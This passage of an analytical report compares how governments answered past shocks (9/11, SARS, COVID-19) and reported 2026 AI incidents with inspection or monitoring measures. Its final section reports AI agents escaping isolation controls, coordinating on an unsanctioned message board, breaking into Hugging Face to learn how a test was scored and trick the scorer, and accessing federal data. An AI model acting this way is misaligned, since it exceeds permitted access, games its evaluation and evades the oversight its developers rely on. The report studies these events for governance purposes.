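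A second response was to expand surveillance. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks, with only one senator voting against it. Several of the new powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress later extended most of them. President Bush had also secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and a secret court later approved this under the Act. The public learned of the programme only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

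In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, almost fourteen years after it began. The board did judge a separate programme aimed at foreigners abroad to be valuable. But secret emergency powers are hard to correct, because voters and most legislators do not know that there is anything to review. These powers also did not let any foreign government or international body see what was happening inside the United States. The attacks therefore led to more monitoring of private life, much as Bostrom's argument would predict, but did not bring the world any closer to international inspections.

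The third response was a rapid expansion of biodefence research. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from less than $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year, and many universities and agencies built high-security laboratories. The money also paid for vaccine stockpiles and better treatments for anthrax. More people now worked with dangerous agents, although Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the letters, had done so before the expansion. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that no agency was responsible for tracking the number of these laboratories.

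Rules on staff and storage became stricter, requiring laboratories to register and staff to undergo background checks, but they did not prevent serious mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an army laboratory at Dugway, in Utah, had for years sent live anthrax, which its staff believed they had killed, to more than 80 laboratories in the United States and abroad. More defensive work also makes verification harder, because an outsider can't easily tell research on defending against a pathogen from research on using it as a weapon.

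### Verification talks since 2022

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the next two decades mostly avoiding the subject. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. In September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

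Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treats this as a valuable political signal from a country that had resisted verification for decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel does not expect AI to solve the basic problem that the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. He thinks it could more plausibly search public information for signs of hidden programmes, or help governments with few staff complete their reports. He warns that the opportunity will pass unless diplomats turn a brief remark into a sustained discussion.

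There has been little sign of that discussion. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the arms control specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no plan followed. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, American officials described many uses of AI but hardly mentioned verification. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but when he called for new thinking on verification at the end of his remarks, he did not mention AI. In August 2026 American delegates were still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures in the working group's text.

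The working group missed its deadline in December 2025 and obtained three more week-long sessions. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes modest progress in February. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to success, because the remaining passages include some of the hardest disputes and none of the agreed text counts unless members accept the whole report. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls remain deeply contested, 25 years after they divided the Ad Hoc Group.

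At the August session the group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses unknown in nature as a reason to hurry. After a bad first day, CBW Events wondered whether the talks needed "a shock to the system". The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Even if that session succeeds, it will not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures for members to consider, and delegates have not yet agreed whether those measures could be binding.

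## SARS, COVID-19 and the pandemic treaty

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 before health workers stopped it. COVID-19, which comes from a related virus, has killed about seven million by official counts. The responses to the two diseases suggest that bigger shocks do not reliably produce stronger rules. SARS led to binding rules in just over two years, and nearly every country has accepted them. The treaty that governments wrote after COVID-19 was still not open for signature in early December 2026. Neither disease led to international inspections.

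### How SARS changed the health regulations

The first known SARS cases appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Officials kept the outbreak quiet, and China did not notify the World Health Organization (WHO) until 11 February 2003, when it reported 305 cases and said the disease was under control. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing had far more patients than the government admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and raised Beijing's count from 37 to more than 300.

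Hospitals isolated patients and traced their contacts, and on 5 July the WHO announced that the outbreak was over. About 8,100 people had fallen ill, and roughly one in ten had died. SARS nearly became a pandemic, and luck played a large part in preventing it. People rarely passed on the virus before they were visibly sick, so isolating the sick was enough to contain it.

China had probably broken no international rule by staying silent. As Phelan and Gostin (2025) explain in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, the regulations then in force descended from nineteenth-century European agreements and covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. WHO members had called for a revision in 1995, but they finished it only after SARS. They adopted the new International Health Regulations in May 2005, with these main provisions:

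- What states must report. A government must notify the WHO of any event that may amount to an international health emergency. A decision chart asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, and whether it could spread abroad or lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers are enough.
- How fast. Governments should assess urgent events within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
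- Unofficial information. The WHO may use reports from doctors, journalists or other governments and ask the country concerned to confirm them. The country owes a first reply within 24 hours. If it turns down the WHO's offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.
- Declaring an emergency. The WHO's director-general may do this even if the affected country objects, but the recommendations that follow are not binding.

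The right to use unofficial information was the most important change because it left governments with less to gain from concealing outbreaks. Radiation detectors in Sweden had similarly made the Chernobyl accident harder to conceal. The duty to share information also covers unusual outbreaks of any origin, so it would apply to an engineered virus, including one made with the help of AI.

The regulations are at level 2 on the intrusiveness scale. Governments report outbreaks and, each year, their own progress in carrying out the rules. WHO staff can enter a country only if it agrees, and governments face no penalty for failing to report.

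Agreement was easier because officials had been working on a revision for years and scientists had identified the virus by mid-April 2003, which limited dispute about the cause. The WHO had also used unofficial reports during the outbreak, and its members endorsed the practice in May 2003, before the outbreak ended, so the new rules partly wrote down what the WHO was already doing.

The WHO's assembly also has an unusual legal power to adopt health regulations that bind every member state that does not reject them by a deadline, without waiting for each parliament to ratify them. The regulations now have 196 parties. No international body for AI has a comparable power.

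### Why Ebola changed little

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 devastated Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. It killed more than 11,300 people, nearly fifteen times as many as SARS. The WHO learned of the epidemic in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August.

Several expert reviews followed, but governments did not rewrite the main rules. The regulations already allowed the WHO to raise the alarm, but it had been slow to do so. Most countries had also missed a 2012 deadline for building the laboratories and reporting systems the regulations required. A stricter duty to report would not have helped a district hospital that couldn't test for Ebola. Only a handful of people caught Ebola or were diagnosed with it outside Africa, which limited the political pressure on richer governments. Similarly, among nuclear accidents, only Chernobyl, which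 contaminated many other countries, led to new treaties.

After Ebola, the WHO set up a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund. In 2016 it began organising external evaluations, in which foreign experts visit a country to judge how well prepared it is. More than 100 countries have had one, but only by invitation, as with the IAEA's reviews of reactors. Ebola therefore produced no new binding agreement (level 0). The list of amendments in Phelan and Gostin does include one from 2014, which made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life instead of ten years.

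### COVID-19 and the proposals for inspectors

The rule on unofficial information worked fairly well at the start of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a statement from health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. They asked China for details the next day and got a reply on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. But police were reprimanding doctors who had warned colleagues, and until 20 January Chinese officials maintained there was no clear evidence of sustained spread between people. The WHO could not send anyone to check without China's permission.

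Earlier access might have saved two or three weeks, but it could not have made other governments use the time well. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and many countries did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up to review the pandemic, later called February a lost month.

UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025) puts the COVID-19 death toll at around seven million. Official counts miss many deaths, and the WHO has estimated that nearly 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, far below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation, but many times the toll of all the other shocks since 1945 that led governments to negotiate over inspections.

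There were also several proposals for inspectors. In April 2020 the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the WHO powers like those of weapons inspectors. China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and restricted beef imports, though it gave other reasons. In May 2021 the Independent Panel recommended that the WHO be able to investigate dangerous pathogens in every country, with access to sites at short notice, which would have been level 4. In January 2022 the United States proposed a milder version, in which governments would make reasonable efforts to give the WHO short-term access and would have to explain a refusal. The rules that governments eventually adopted include none of these proposals.

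### A failure of attribution

Governments quickly agreed on which virus caused COVID-19 but still disagree about where it came from. The two main explanations are that it passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, and that it escaped through an accident connected with research in the city.

An international team went to Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. Its members spent two of their four weeks in quarantine. In a joint report, they and Chinese scientists called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. When the WHO proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits, China refused.

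In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided the genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients that the group requested, or enough information about the animals on sale in Wuhan and safety in the city's laboratories. American intelligence agencies were divided, and most had low confidence in their conclusions.

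The possible explanations for COVID-19's origin call for different preventive measures. A laboratory accident would be a strong argument for inspecting laboratories, while an infected animal would direct attention to farms, markets and the wildlife trade. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Under its article on prevention (WHO, 2025), countries should reduce the risk of infection from animals and manage laboratory risks through training and safe practices, but outsiders have no power to check that they do either.

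The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 also made access harder to negotiate. Inspections would have been most useful for settling the origin, but a laboratory visit might show that a country had caused millions of deaths, so its government could treat any request for access as an accusation. A similar problem could follow an AI accident if the company under suspicion held the only good records on its servers.

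However, the virus's origin was probably not decisive by itself. China had resisted outside investigation before the laboratory theory became prominent, and many other governments had their own reasons to keep inspectors out.

### What governments agreed to

Political leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021 (The Independent Panel, *IGWG 6 Statement*, 2026). At a special session that December, WHO members decided to negotiate one. Days earlier, South African scientists had reported the omicron variant, and many countries had responded by banning travellers from southern Africa, which could discourage countries from reporting outbreaks promptly.

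The talks split into two sets. One revised the 2005 regulations and ended on 1 June 2024, the last day of the WHO's annual assembly, after coming close to collapse. Phelan and Gostin describe a new power for the director-general to declare a "pandemic emergency", a financing mechanism and a committee to help states carry out the rules. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says that the amendments give the WHO no new powers. Both descriptions are defensible, because the director-general can now raise a higher level of alarm but still can't order a government to do anything or enter a country without its consent. The amendments took effect for most members in September 2025 and leave the regulations at level 2.

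Negotiators held 13 formal rounds of talks before finishing the text of the Pandemic Agreement in April 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). In May, 124 countries voted for it in committee and none voted against. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland. Some of the eleven did so because they were worried about sovereignty.

The text reflects those worries. Countries must strengthen their surveillance for new diseases, but subject to national law and "the availability of resources", and they report on their own progress. The full text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025) provides for a body to review these reports, but it must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Another clause states that the WHO gains no authority to change national policies or to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel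 bans. Opponents had claimed for years that the treaty would give the WHO such powers, and having to deny this left negotiators in a weak position to ask for inspectors.

| | SARS | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 774 | About 11,300 | About 7 million |
| Agreement on the cause | Yes, within weeks | Yes | On the virus, but not on its origin |
| Time from the WHO's alarm to a new binding text | 2 years 2 months | None adopted | 4 years 4 months for the amendments, nearly 5 years 4 months for the agreement |
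| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No new text | Amendments only |
| Level of the result | 2 | 0 | 2 for the amendments; 2 on paper for the agreement, but 0 so far |

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of what they produced, with at least half donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

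Countries were already arguing over virus samples and access to vaccines before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines made this complaint much stronger. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were giving boosters.

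Many developing countries see disease surveillance as a service they provide to the rest of the world, and want binding promises in return. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares two proposals from July 2026. The Africa Group's proposal would leave samples and raw data with the countries that supplied them and require users to accept legal obligations early. The European Union's would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that blanket obligations from the earliest stages would slow research and burden small companies, which might then avoid the system.

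A vaccine developer cannot wait for legal negotiations during an outbreak, but a country that has already handed over a virus has little left to bargain with. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria, speaking for African states, as objecting to "access by design and benefit by convenience".

This dispute also helps explain the lack of inspection powers. Developing countries were already asking for benefits in return for samples, and would probably have asked for much more in return for accepting inspectors. Rich countries had not yet agreed to the terms for samples. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. Pandemic negotiators never reached a similar bargain over access to laboratories.

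The annex was due in May 2026, but members extended the talks by a year, and a round in September ended without consensus even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. Delegates reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks in November, but News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds since July 2025 have ended without an agreement. More rounds are planned for January, February and March, and the annex is now due in May 2027. Countries can sign the pandemic agreement only after the assembly adopts the annex, and sixty must then ratify it. As of early December 2026, no country had signed or ratified it.

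The test ban negotiators of 1963 dealt with their hardest problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The pandemic negotiators instead deferred theirs to an annex, and the treaty text adopted in 2025 cannot take effect until that annex is agreed. If the annex fails, the treaty might never enter into force.

Fading attention has not helped the talks. The WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, two years before members adopted the agreement. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) notes that members settled both the amendments and the agreement at the last minute, which suggests that deadlines moved the talks more than fear did. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects was still warning against delay in September 2026. But fading attention explains the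 delay better than it explains the lack of inspectors, since Morrison's proposal failed while the pandemic dominated the news.

### A treaty without the United States

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop taking part in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 the government also rejected the amended health regulations, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). It said the amendments threatened American sovereignty, although they were weaker than what the United States had proposed in 2022.

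The other members adopted the Pandemic Agreement anyway, which shows that a large majority of states can agree on a binding text without the most powerful one. China's vote in favor is encouraging, but it also reflects how little outside scrutiny the agreement would allow, in China or anywhere else.

The American absence matters because the United States had been the WHO's largest donor and is home to several of the biggest vaccine companies. These companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government has no obligation to encourage them to. They can also get many genetic sequences from open databases without promising anything in return. At the November talks, Pakistan answered that finding data is different from having timely and lawful access to it. That is true, but a company in a hurry may disregard the difference.

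The United States is harder to blame for the lack of inspection powers. American diplomats took part in the talks for three years, and the drafts granted no such powers when they left. The agreement lost much of its potential funding and vaccine supply with their departure, but it probably would not have been much more intrusive if they had stayed.

A pandemic treaty can also work without a great power better than an AI treaty could. A new virus may emerge in almost any country, so better surveillance in 120 of them would be useful even if the United States stayed out. The companies that train the most advanced AI models are concentrated in the United States and China. If either country stayed out of an AI treaty, many of the most dangerous systems would go unmonitored, however many other governments signed it.

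## The AI incidents of 2026 and how governments answered

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its newest AI model from the public because the model was so good at hacking. In July, AI agents run by its rival OpenAI broke into another company's computers without any human telling them to. Both events were warning shots, though neither came close to a catastrophe. By early December governments had responded with an executive order, export controls, a voluntary accord, a lawsuit and two international declarations, but none of these measures lets foreign inspectors into an AI company.

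### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. It attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

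Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven large partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

The Mythos announcement demonstrated a capability, since nobody had used the model to do harm. AI companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, so some scepticism was reasonable. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much more useful for finding them. The announcement still got officials' attention, perhaps partly because Anthropic was giving up sales to make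 its point.

### The June order and the export controls

President Trump had planned to sign an order on vetting AI models in May but postponed it. He said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a weaker version less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

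Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

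Mythos very probably caused this order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says so directly. Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and most of its provisions concern defence against hacking, the danger Mythos had demonstrated. Chesterman also noted in mid-2026 that the model seemed to be changing how governments weighed the risk.

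On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to ban foreign nationals, even those employed by American companies, from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

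No attack had taken place, but researchers at Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive raised it with the White House. Anthropic replied that models already on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

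On 26 June the government let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and received approval for a broad release on 8 July.

The export controls were the most forceful action any government took on AI that year. They lasted 18 days and came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident could not have caused them. They show that a government can get a model withdrawn within a day using powers it already has. But officials had no published standard for using those powers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the Commerce Department's order a "standardless export letter". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but only after an outside assessment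 and with protection against political favouritism.

The controls also reduced what other countries could learn about American AI models. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of negotiating it. Chatham House points out that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes makes it harder to build shared evidence for use in a crisis. In August the administration finished its voluntary testing framework but shared the details only with the participating companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Foreign governments could hardly judge whether American testing was strict enough to rely on.

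### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

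Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. A few agents refused to take part, and one noted that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

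In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and two days later the company publicly admitted that its agents were responsible.

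So the victim raised the alarm before the company whose agents were attacking it did, much as a Swedish power station exposed the Chernobyl accident. Foreign governments would be less likely to detect an escape that stayed inside the developer's own computers. OpenAI's agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

OpenAI's admission settled who was responsible, but its account of the deeper cause is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI blames training that had reinforced cheating, agents' persistence with impossible tasks, and their willingness to adopt one another's goals. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the investigators' agreement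 with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned remedies.

The investigators thus had much the same standing as the IAEA's visiting experts at nuclear plants. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, complains more broadly that institutions investigate only afterwards, and only as far as companies choose to share their data. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations with deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

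### Why OpenAI called it a warning shot

OpenAI used the term because the agents had worked around technical controls, cooperated through unapproved channels, and taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". It added that many other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon be as capable. Researchers had long predicted this sort of behaviour, and now it had happened to a real company.

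The failure of control was serious, but the harm it could have caused that week was fairly modest, so the incident still falls well short of a near-catastrophe. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. To cause mass deaths, they would have needed a very different target and much more ability to act in the physical world.

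One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, governments that are waiting for a more frightening warning may not get one before a catastrophe.

Public reaction was mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked within a day whether regulation would follow. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning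 shot* (2026).

### The White House accord and its auditors

Trump's statements changed repeatedly during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he hosted technology executives who signed a voluntary safety accord. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he accepted that AI's bad elements needed careful management. His worry about China had hardly changed since he postponed the order in May.

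The White House's accord with the AI industry contained four commitments and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord reflects the administration's preference for voluntary measures. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

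The Hugging Face incident probably contributed to the accord, which came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but a run of smaller incidents and a split in the industry explain the accord better than that one break-in does. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. That month Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for AI development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

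A government task force now oversees AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders discussed no new laws, but they warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems to the government.

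On 3 December the task force published deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

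The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies. Even so, the audits could cover internal models, which the June order misses because it gives the government access to a model shortly before its release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. An auditor who could examine a company's internal research might have learned about the message boards in May. These auditors' access will depend on contracts that the companies themselves will sign.

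### A lawsuit and the companies' own restraint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit is the government action that follows most directly from the July incident, but it responds to harm already done and so is not preventive governance. A large penalty might still make other companies more careful.

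California and New York both passed preventive laws before the incidents of 2026. Since 1 January, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face attack probably did not meet that test. New York's law, passed in December 2025, is similar.

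OpenAI itself made the quickest changes. It paused part of the training of its newest models, isolated its research systems more strictly, and began monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training with tools. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. OpenAI attributes these steps to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra.

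Both companies made larger proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also hold back new frontier models from general release until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which suggests that one company can do little by slowing down alone.

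Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work on the idea but objected that the measure would be easy to game. No treaty could use such limits until this dispute is settled, because inspectors can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure. If companies and specialists settle it now, they will do some of the softening up that Kingdon thought a proposal needs before a policy window opens.

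### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

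The promise of alerts would have been useful in July, and the year's incidents may well have encouraged it. But France was already gathering governments to discuss AI before 2026, so the Paris Call might have happened anyway.

Two weeks later Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 leaves out most near misses, so an AI agreement that included them would improve on it.

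The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The incidents gave him a stronger case for a framework, but he was building on the UN's existing scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was due in early July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about its agents.

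The summit's declaration mainly urged investment in AI for developing countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. In the pandemic talks, developing countries similarly wanted vaccines in return for virus samples. To get developing countries to accept monitoring, a future AI treaty would probably have to offer them access to computing power.

### China's plans for an AI emergency

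China began planning for AI emergencies before the incidents of 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the main steps. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Official guidelines issued that September divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and recommend real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

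Since 2023 China has also required security assessments before the release of AI services that could influence public opinion. In this respect it goes further than the United States, where Trump has cited competition with China as a reason for caution about oversight. But these assessments deal mostly with political content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped and recommend compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities.

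None of these measures lets another country check what Chinese companies are doing. But China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, so it does not oppose international institutions in principle. Chatham House saw promising signs of talks between Washington and Beijing in July 2026, but thought the race between them made agreement on safety hard. Beijing can also regard the year's two main events as failures or boasts by American companies, which gives it little reason to open its own laboratories to foreign inspection.

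### How the responses score

On the intrusiveness scale, a measure that only helps a government watch its own companies scores 0, however strict it is.

| Response in 2026 | Who it covers | Legal force | Did a 2026 event cause it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June | US developers | Voluntary for companies | Yes, mainly Mythos | 0 |
| Export controls, 12 to 30 June | Anthropic | Compulsory | Yes, a reported weakness in safeguards | 0 |
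| OpenAI's pause and new monitoring, from July | OpenAI | Voluntary | Yes, partly Hugging Face | 0 |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six US companies | Voluntary | Probably, several incidents together | 0 |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries, ten companies | Voluntary | Unclear | 1 at most |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | OpenAI | Depends on the court | Yes, Hugging Face | 0 |
| Bridgetown declaration, 23 November | International | Voluntary | Partly, at most | 0 |
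| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Anthropic | Voluntary | Anthropic says no | 0 |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | AI companies | Proposal only | Not clearly | 0 |

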